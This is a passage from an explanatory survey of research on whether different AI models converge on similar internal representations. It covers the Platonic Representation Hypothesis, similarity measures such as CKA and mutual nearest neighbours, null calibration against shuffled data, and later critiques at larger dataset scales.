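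*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) makes the broader claim that scale reorganises how models represent reasoning instead of just making their reasoning more reliable. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found a less consistent relationship between scale and geometry. It measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble those on a branching tree. Parameter count alone predicted this resemblance only weakly, and the effect of size changed direction between subject areas. Most of the effect appeared in the first few layers and near the last, while the middle layers looked much the same at every size.

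## Do models' representations become more alike as models improve?

In most published comparisons, stronger models are more alike than weaker models in which inputs they represent as similar. This trend appears among image models, between image models and language models, and among models of molecules and materials. But the similarity scores between image and language models are low in absolute terms, and two models can have similar representations that are both inaccurate.

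Huh and colleagues' *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that as models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, they approach one shared representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows.

### Swapping layers between networks

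The earlier evidence came mostly from image classifiers. In *model stitching*, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, researchers join the first $\ell$ layers of network B to the remaining layers of network A. Between them they put a simple layer $s$, usually linear, and train only that layer. The penalty is the increase in A's error:

$$\text{stitching penalty} = \min_s \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

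Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found a penalty of at most 3 percentage points between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most 5 points between a network trained with labels and one trained without them. Layers from an untrained network gave a high penalty, so the joining layer alone doesn't explain the low penalties. Layers from a network with more data, more width or longer training could improve a weaker network. CKA can't show that one representation is better than another, because it gives a single score for the pair.

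Stitching may overstate how similar two networks' representations are. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of one small image network could feed into much earlier layers of another with little loss of accuracy. They suspect the joining layer sometimes produces an input that happens to work but differs from the representation the receiving network normally uses.

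Kornblith and colleagues varied the width of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As width increased, CKA between networks with different starting weights approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but their later layers differed.

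### Comparing 78 image models

Huh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 78 image models with different designs, training methods and datasets. They measured each model's competence by how many of 19 classification tasks it solved with a linear probe, counting a task as solved if the probe reached at least 80% of the best score any model achieved. They then grouped the models by competence and calculated the average mutual kNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and $k = 10$.

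Models in the more competent groups had representations more similar to one another. Since competence here is a kind of probe accuracy, the result also shows that decodability and similarity rose together.

It doesn't isolate the effect of competence, however. Sixty-one of the models were ResNets, an older design, and most of these were each trained on a different dataset, many of them synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers. If the most competent group contained mainly transformers trained on ordinary photographs, their representations might be alike partly because the models had similar designs and training data.

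### Matching pictures with captions

Models that learn from the same pictures can agree because they have picked up the same quirks of the dataset. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, agreement between models trained on entirely different types of data is stronger evidence that they have learned something about the world. Huh and colleagues tested this with the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions mentioned earlier:

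1. They ran the pictures through each image model and saved one activation per picture at every layer.
2. They ran the captions through each language model and averaged the activations of each caption's tokens, again at every layer.
3. They cut off unusually large values and scaled every activation to the same length.
4. They calculated mutual kNN with $k = 10$ for every pairing of an image-model layer with a language-model layer, and kept the highest score.

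They plotted this score against how well the language model predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Loss per token isn't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, so they used the loss per byte:

$$\text{performance} = 1 - \text{bits per byte}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in bits}}{\text{total bytes of text}}$$

A model that needs 0.7 bits per byte therefore scores 0.3.

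The main comparison covered 11 language models (by Quanta Magazine's count) from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Their agreement with the image models rose roughly linearly with language performance. Better image models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP models, whose training includes captions, had the highest agreement, but it fell after further training on image classification alone.

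The highest score was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and the maximum is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. Keeping the best of many layer pairings inflates the score, which is one reason later researchers introduced null calibration (rescaling against shuffled data).

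Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which may lower the scores. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model shorten detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, and agreement was higher for the longer versions. But Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most data doesn't translate so easily. Scores on this dataset may therefore overstate the general agreement between the two kinds of model.

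The trend also depends on how the researchers measured it. Activations at a caption's last token did not agree strongly with image models, unlike the averaged activations. With a variant of CKA restricted to each item's $k$ nearest neighbours, the trend became less clear as $k$ increased towards the size of the dataset. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the hypothesis predicts full agreement, and that sharing neighbours is a much weaker standard. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence weakens under measures that require closer agreement on distances.

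### Agreement with image models and benchmark scores

Huh and colleagues also plotted language models' scores on two benchmarks against their agreement with DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The language models included newer families such as Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with agreement, while scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose suddenly once agreement was high enough.

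The models may be improving steadily, with the sudden rise coming from how GSM8K is scored. Each problem takes several steps, but only the final answer counts. Suppose a problem has six steps and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%. If mistakes are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 5% to 12%, 26% and 53%.

Neither plot shows that agreement causes the higher scores. Agreement also rises as models get better at predicting text, so it may correlate with benchmark scores only because better text prediction raises both.

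### Why might models converge?

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. One is training on more tasks. A representation that works for a hundred tasks must also work for any ten of them, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of suitable representations. Predicting varied text amounts to many tasks. But the representations that remain needn't resemble each other, and the argument applies only to models trained for a broad range of tasks. They accept that a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

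Another proposed cause is capacity. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best representation. This assumes that a single best representation exists, that different training objectives favour it, and that training has enough data and works well enough to find it.

Greater capacity could also make models less alike, since a larger network has more ways to produce the same outputs. The third cause, a bias towards simple solutions, could counteract this. Training often includes explicit penalties on complexity, and neural networks seem to tend towards simple solutions even without them. If this bias grows stronger with size, large models should settle on a smaller range of solutions. This would make them more alike only if the simplest solution were also roughly the same for different designs.

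The experiments can't separate these causes, because larger models usually train on more data. Huh and colleagues also mention causes unrelated to the structure of the world. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware.

### How pictures and text could lead to the same representation

Huh and colleagues make part of their argument precise for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. A *contrastive learner* sees two observations and learns to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability of drawing observations $a$ and $b$ as a nearby pair, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ their separate probabilities. If the learner bases its judgement on the product of the two activations, the best possible activations $f$ satisfy

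$$f(a)^\top f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. This is the same log ratio that static embeddings approximate for words.

Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or sentence. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as their events do, and so do the matching sentences. This makes the right-hand side the same for both, apart from the constant, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only sentences would end up with the same table of similarities.

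The result also requires enough data, successful training and a world in which the probabilities vary smoothly enough for products of activations to represent the log ratios exactly. The one-to-one assumption is the least realistic, since a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a sentence can't convey everything about seeing a solar eclipse. For such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which models converge only as far as their shared information and capacity allow.

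"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests for convergence using colours, which appear in both photographs and text. It estimates how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in photographs, and separately measures the distances between 20 colour words in language models. Both methods gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled the way people perceive them. The arrangement from photographs came from co-occurrence alone, so models could converge in this way by learning only the statistics of their data.

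### When equal predictions imply matching activations

A separate line of theory covers next-token predictors directly. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute the probability of token $y$ after text $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's activation and $g(y)$ is the token's vector in the unembedding. Most language models have this form. Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same width $d$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Comparing two tokens $a$ and $b$ cancels the denominator, so

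$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top f(x) = \log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = \big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x)$$

Take $d$ such pairs of tokens and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of two matrices, $G$ and $G'$. If the pairs are varied enough for both matrices to be invertible, then

$$G^\top f(x) = G'^\top f'(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (G'^\top)^{-1} G^\top$$

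The two models' last-layer activations must therefore be linear transformations of each other. The variety condition is easy to meet in practice, since GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of only about a thousand.

Any linear probe on one model can therefore be converted into an equally accurate probe on the other, because $w^\top f(x) = (A^{-\top}w)^\top f'(x)$. But the transformation $A$ can stretch some directions far more than others, which can change which items are neighbours. Two models with identical predictions could therefore contain exactly the same linearly decodable information and still have low mutual kNN or CKA scores.

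*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models of different widths, where only the parts of the activations that affect the predictions have to match. It also proves that, under certain conditions, some linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One of these properties is that a linear probe can read the model's answer to a question from its activation before the question appears. The proofs assume that the models share a vocabulary.

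Real models never have exactly equal predictions, and close predictions don't guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this with two models whose activations form one cluster for each answer. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, and each answer's unembedding vector moves with its cluster. As these vectors get longer, both models give almost all the probability to the same answers, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but their activations stay as different as before.

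Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in real CIFAR-10 classifiers, some of which had quite different representations despite performing about equally well. But the proof relies on near-certain predictions, and text often has several plausible next tokens, so good language models may not be able to differ as much as the proof implies. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

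Roeder and colleagues also found that similarity rose as they increased the number of hidden units in small image networks from 64 to 8,192. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the models' last layers were much more strongly correlated with each other than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. It offers less support for the picture-caption results, where the best match could come from any layer.

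### Molecules, materials and simulated environments

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas written as text as input, and others take the positions of atoms. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors had representations closer to the best model's. This held both within and between model families, and a local and a global similarity measure gave consistent results. Training data influenced similarity more than a model's design did. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar finding for seven models of the forces between atoms.

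Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied learned simulators that predict what a camera will see after a robot or other agent acts. Each simulator combined a different frozen image model with a trainable predictor of the same design. The researchers tracked how closely each predictor's neighbours matched those of one reference simulator over ten rounds of training in five environments.

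Predictors that used transformer image models generally became more like the reference. After one round of training, they were usually less similar to it than the frozen image models were, but similarity often rose again by the tenth round, so it wasn't just carried over from the image models. The predictor that used a ResNet stayed different throughout. Similarity didn't keep rising steadily when training continued to about 50 rounds.

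Similarity was also a poor guide to success at some tasks. In a maze, the ResNet version reached its goal 76% of the time, while three versions that were much more similar to the reference reached it 72% to 74% of the time. In an object-pushing task, however, the ResNet version succeeded 26% of the time and the other three 88% to 90%. The experiment tracked similarity during training, so it provides little evidence about model size.

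### Agreement with each other or with the world?

Scientific models' representations can become more similar because the models are failing in the same way. Edamadaka and colleagues gave models trained mostly on materials a set of molecules unlike anything in their training data. Nearly all the models produced almost the same representation, which contained little information, and one model they examined closely made larger errors in predicting energy. By a global measure, the models' representations were more similar for these molecules than for familiar materials.

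Language models' representations could also be alike because certain words appear together in their training text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that words on related topics clustered together reliably in three of four models, but synonyms that looked unrelated did so in only one. This result fits the idea that the models agree mainly because of such word patterns, but four models are too few to settle the matter.

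Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object on philosophical grounds that finding the same internal state in two models doesn't settle what the state represents. Suppose a state becomes active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there was no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It remains when a second model has the same state, because both models may respond to the horse.

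Landau and Keren therefore argue that the evidence could support the modest reading of the hypothesis, that models learn similar statistical structure from their data, but not the stronger reading, that they are recovering the structure of reality. *Reality and Practice* similarly argues that the mathematics leads only to a co-occurrence statistic. It proposes instead that models converge on how people currently use words and pictures, which can change over time.

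Landau and Keren argue that to support the stronger claim, researchers would need to show what the shared activations do inside each model and how they contribute to success or failure at a task. Similarity scores can't show this, so researchers need experiments that change the activations, as in the work on chess and Othello models.

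## Does the convergence remain after correcting for width and depth?

Larger models have longer activations and more layers, and both can raise the similarity score of two models that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects and repeated the comparison of image and language models. After the correction, more capable language models still shared more nearest neighbours with image models, but much of the upward trend in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Two later papers dispute what this result means for global similarity.

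### Wide activations raise CKA by chance

Suppose the activations of two models are pure noise, unrelated to each other. Their CKA should ideally be zero, but it isn't. CKA depends on the covariances between the numbers in one model's activations and those in the other's:

$$\tilde C = \frac{1}{n-1} X^\top Y$$

As before, $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations for the same $n$ items, with column averages subtracted. For independent noise of variance 1, with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, Gröger and colleagues prove that

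$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

Every true covariance is zero, but estimates from $n$ items differ slightly from zero, with an average squared error of $1/(n-1)$. Because the errors are squared, positive and negative ones don't cancel, and all $d_x d_y$ of them add up.

CKA then divides by a measure of how much each model's own activations vary, which cancels only part of this growth. For normally distributed noise and two models of width $d$, the chance level comes to roughly

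$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.80 at 4,096 and 0.89 at 8,192.

Width also hides real differences in similarity. If matching numbers in the two models had a correlation of 0.5 and were otherwise independent, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited items. With 1,024 items and a width of 4,096, it would be about 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true similarity. In very wide random activations, any two items are almost at right angles, so in both models' tables each item is similar only to itself.

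Real activations are less extreme, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi and colleagues give an exact chance level for any two sets of activations, averaged over all ways of mismatching the items:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}, \qquad r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along a model's $i$-th principal component, and $r$ is its *effective dimension*. If ten components vary equally and the rest not at all, $r$ is 10. If one component dominates, $r$ is close to 1. Two models with an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance level of about 0.05 on 1,024 items, whatever their width. Width therefore affects the chance level only by raising the effective dimension, which it does seem to do in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths on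 the same 1,024 pictures, the size of the correction correlated at 0.88 with the two models' combined width.

Mutual kNN's chance level doesn't depend on width. It is $k/(n-1)$, or 0.0098 for $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$ items. If two models are unrelated, an item's $k$ neighbours in one model are effectively a random draw from the other $n-1$ items, so each has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the second model.

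### More layers mean more chances of a high score

Huh and colleagues reported the highest score from any layer pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. The best of 3,200 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144, much as searching over layers can inflate probe accuracy.

Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this inflation. Let $M$ be the number of layer pairs, $\mu$ the average chance score and $\sigma$ a measure of its spread. The probability that at least one score exceeds some high value is no more than $M$ times the largest such probability for a single pair. If high scores are no more common than in a normal distribution, it follows that

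$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The square root of the logarithm is 2.23 for 144 pairs and 2.84 for 3,200. So 22 times as many comparisons raise the limit on the inflation by only 27%. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.6 for 3,200. As with probes, the similarity of neighbouring layers makes the real difference smaller.

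This kind of luck adds little when there are 1,024 items. For *unbiased CKA*, a version whose formula brings the average chance level to zero, Shi and colleagues calculate a standard deviation over random mismatches of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.0014. Even the best of 3,200 pairs would be only about 0.005 above chance. With ordinary CKA, a bigger problem is that each layer has its own chance level, so a search over layers can favour one where unrelated models already score highly.

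### Finding the chance level by shuffling

Real activations don't follow a neat distribution, so Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the activations themselves. For two models A and B, their null calibration works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score for every pairing of a layer in A with a layer in B, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the items in B, so that A's activation for one picture lines up with B's activation for a different picture's caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of B.
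3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, 200 to 500 times in all.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold $c$ that only the top 5% exceed. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of the 501 scores, counting from the lowest.
6. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

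$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right)$$

In the noise example, setting the threshold at the chance level of 0.80 would correct the score from 0.85 to 0.25, the true similarity. The actual threshold is slightly above the average chance level, so the corrected score would be a little lower.

Step 2 needs a single shuffle for all layers because a model's layers build on one another and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Shuffling each layer separately would make the scores behave more like independent draws. The highest shuffled score would then be too high, and the correction would penalise deep models too heavily. A single shuffle preserves the relationships between layers within each model and removes only the match between pictures and captions.

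Shuffling before taking the maximum also matters. In tests on random activations, Gröger and colleagues found that if they corrected each layer pair separately and then took the highest corrected score, that score still rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the rise, and unrelated activations passed the threshold no more than 5% of the time.

The method assumes that the items are interchangeable. If a dataset contains ten photographs of the same football match, for example, researchers need to shuffle whole groups instead of single pictures.

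### Retesting 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 image models, using the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions from the original study. The width of the activations ranged from about a fifth of the number of pictures to eight times that number. For each measure, they correlated similarity with the language models' capability ranking.

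| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

*Procrustes distance* is the mismatch that remains after rotating one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. Gröger and colleagues convert it to a similarity score. They tested it on only 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 image models, because it takes longer to calibrate.

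Calibration roughly halves the correlations for linear CKA and Procrustes distance and leaves those for mutual kNN almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence mostly disappears. But a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so the table alone doesn't rule out some global convergence.

The high correlation for uncalibrated CKA is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw with that measure, because correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not by how much. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) cites the weak trend as a reason to doubt that the original finding extended beyond neighbour overlap.

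All 204 pairs of image and language models scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual kNN, so they share some global structure. By calibrated CKA, however, the larger models share little or no more of it than the smaller ones. Results for videos and text were similar, although small video models had low neighbour agreement regardless of the language model's size.

### The "Aristotelian" hypothesis

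Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an *Aristotelian* one, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on an overall geometry. This claim is weaker, since two models can give each item the same neighbours but still differ in their overall geometry. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in his *Categories*.

They also argue that models don't converge on the distances to those neighbours. Their evidence is a version of CKA that replaces the similarity between two items at distance $D$ with

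$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ now sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near zero and most pairs weren't significantly above chance.

This is a weak test of whether distances agree. At a distance of 1, the formula gives $e^{-50}$, effectively zero. Unless items are very close together, nearly every entry in each model's table is close to zero, except each item's similarity to itself. That would explain the raw scores near 1 and leave the calibrated version with almost nothing to compare.

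Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that no similarity measure has a known correct scale, so their results are evidence about convergence, not proof of it. They leave open why neighbours would converge when global geometry doesn't.

### The correction can itself remove a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can make a real trend disappear. The highest score in the real data may come from one layer pair, while the highest shuffled score comes from another pair with a larger effective dimension. The threshold then reflects the layers with the highest chance level, even if the reported score comes from other layers.

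Suppose that a small and a large language model are each compared with the same image model, and that the best layer pair has a chance level of 0.05 in both cases:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest real score | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Highest chance level of any layer pair | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Score calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Score calibrated with the best pair's own chance level | 0.26 | 0.32 |

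Similarity at the best layer pair rises, but the calibrated maximum falls because another layer in the larger model has a higher effective dimension.

To see whether this happens in real models, Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size within four families. Calibrating the maximum CKA lowered the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for the original LLaMA models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. The raw score rose faster with size than the chance threshold in Pythia, but not in the other three families.

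When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that the question of global convergence is still open. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, which is too few for a statistically significant trend.

Mutual kNN mostly avoids this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer. Unbiased CKA should avoid it too, since its chance level is always zero. In the four families Shi and colleagues tested, calibration changed the trend in unbiased CKA by 0.06 or less, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues report for the same measure. Shi and colleagues calculated trends within families, while Gröger and colleagues calculated them across all the models, but subtracting a small and nearly constant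 threshold shouldn't change either kind of correlation much.

A seemingly minor choice in preparing the data can affect the result more than calibration does. Similarity in the middle layers of BLOOMZ rose with model size when Huh and colleagues' cut-off for unusually large activation values was used and the average chance score was subtracted, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN. When Shi and colleagues left out the cut-off and only scaled the activations to the same length, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbour agreement therefore remains after calibration, but not under every reasonable way of measuring it.

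### Separating relations from distances

CKA compares all pairs of items and depends on how similar they are, while mutual kNN considers only close pairs and ignores exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues point out that either difference could explain why the two measures give different results. To separate the two explanations, they needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances.

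They chose the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. To build it, go through the pairs of items from the closest to the farthest, and link a pair only if no chain of existing links already connects it. With $n$ items, the tree always has $n-1$ links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common:

$$s_{\mathrm{tree}} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

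where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of links. In the earlier example of five cities, model A's tree runs Lisbon–Madrid–Paris–Warsaw–Moscow and model B's runs Lisbon–Madrid–Warsaw–Paris–Moscow. They share the links Lisbon–Madrid and Paris–Warsaw, two out of four, for a score of 0.5. The chance level is $2/n$, which is 0.4 for five cities but only 0.002 for 1,024 items.

You and colleagues then made both measures sensitive to distance. Instead of counting each shared neighbour or link as 1, they gave it a weight of

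$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances between the two items in each model, divided by that model's 90th-percentile distance. The tolerance $\tau$ sets how closely the distances must match. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1 and 0.00007 when it is 0.01. With an unlimited tolerance, every shared link counts fully and the original measures return.

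They tested the same kinds of models as Gröger and colleagues, again with 204 pairs, and calibrated the highest score over all layers in the same way. Without a distance requirement, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. The table shows the results as the requirement became stricter.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Significant pairs, neighbours | Significant pairs, tree |
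|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 204 | 204 |
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, because a smaller tolerance penalises any mismatch more. The figure for $\tau = 1$ gives a rough idea of the mismatch. If the mismatch were the same for every shared neighbour, keeping 86% of the score would mean that the distances differed by about 17%. Distances between high-dimensional activations often vary little, so 17% could cover much of their range.

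Whether distance agreement rises with model size is a separate question, and a uniform fall in the scores wouldn't affect the answer. You and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between size and similarity within each model family, then averaged over families:

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Language-model size, neighbours | Language-model size, tree | Image-model size, neighbours | Image-model size, tree |
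|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.17 |

For language models, the trend is much weaker once distances have to match closely. For image models, it remains fairly strong at a tolerance of 0.01 and breaks down only at the strictest tolerance. Distances therefore converge less than relations do, but the results don't show that distances fail to converge.

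You et al. conclude that the difference between relations and distances matters most, and that convergence in relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They found the same weakening with a distance measure that adapts to the local shape of the data, with cosine similarity, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

### How global is a spanning tree?

The tree measure partly depends on nearest neighbours, because the tree must include every item's link to its single nearest neighbour. That link is the shortest one that could connect the item to the rest. You et al. found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree and neighbour scores across the 204 pairs, and interpreted it as a sign that local and global relations converge together. However, the shared nearest-neighbour links alone could produce much of this correlation.

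Shi and colleagues measured tree overlap in 136 pairs of image and language models. About 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining shared links join separate clusters, so they are a better test of global structure. The models shared more of these links than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in all pairs at the last layer. However, Shi and colleagues could not establish that the overlap grew with model size.

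Image and language models could agree globally despite low CKA scores if they ranked all the distances in the same order but stretched them differently, for example by exaggerating the long ones. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line from one model's squared distances to the other's, then allowing any curve that kept the order. The curve typically explained only another 0.04% to 0.12% of the mismatch, so uneven stretching explains almost none of the disagreement, and the models differ in which pairs of items they place farther apart.

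## Does the convergence hold for fine detail and for newer models?

Image and language models agree on broad categories, but much less on which of many similar pictures are closest to each other. Newer language models also tend to agree with image models less than the 2024 trend predicted, although this depends on the benchmark and the captions. Much of the evidence comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), in which Koepke, Zverev, Ginosar and Efros repeated the original picture-caption experiment with up to 15 million items and 55 language models.

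### Ten neighbours among 1,024 or among millions

In the 2024 experiment, each picture had 1,023 possible neighbours, and the score compared its ten nearest, or about the closest 1%. If 1% of the pictures show dogs, two models can agree on a dog's neighbours just by separating dogs from everything else. Among 15 million pictures, the same dog would have about 150,000 other dogs as possible neighbours. To agree on the nearest ten, the models would also have to weight breed, pose and background in similar ways.

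Suppose the items fall into 100 equally common categories, and two models agree perfectly on the categories but on nothing finer. Each model then fills an item's neighbour list with random members of its category. With $n$ items, the score is about

$$\frac{k}{n/100 - 1}$$

as long as $k$ is smaller than the category.

| Items | Items per category | Score with $k = 10$ | Score with $k = n/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
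| 1,024 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10,240 | 102 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1,024,000 | 10,240 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 15 million | 150,000 | 0.00007 | 1.00 |

The test therefore becomes finer as the collection grows if $k$ stays at 10, but its coarseness doesn't change if $k$ stays at 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues found this pattern in real models, in a milder form. With $k = 10$, the image-text score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million, but with $k = n/100$ it stayed stable. Reselecting the best layers for each collection size didn't prevent the fall. Neither did replacing a million Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions averaging 478 words, though these raised the scores overall.

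A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for a collection that large. It is also over 100 times what the two models in the example would get, so real models seem to share more than 100 broad categories. But Koepke and colleagues found that most of the nearest-neighbour matches remaining in the larger collections were near-duplicates, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently, which models can match with little agreement about fine detail.

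Scores for pairs of models of the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. Some of these pairs were from one family, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared design and training data. The image models DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, agreed less than models from one family, but their score was still far more stable than the image-text score.

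Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. They fitted each pair's score with a power law,

$$\text{score} \propto n^{-b}$$

where a larger $b$ means a faster fall.

| Pairs compared | Median $b$ | Fall in score for ten times as many items |
|---|---|---|
| Language models differing only in random seed | 0.01 | 2% |
| Two image models | 0.21 | 38% |
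| An image model and a language model | 0.57 | 73% |
| Chance | 1.00 | 90% |

Models that agreed only on fixed categories would also lose about 90%, so the image and language models must share some finer structure, though less than two image models do.

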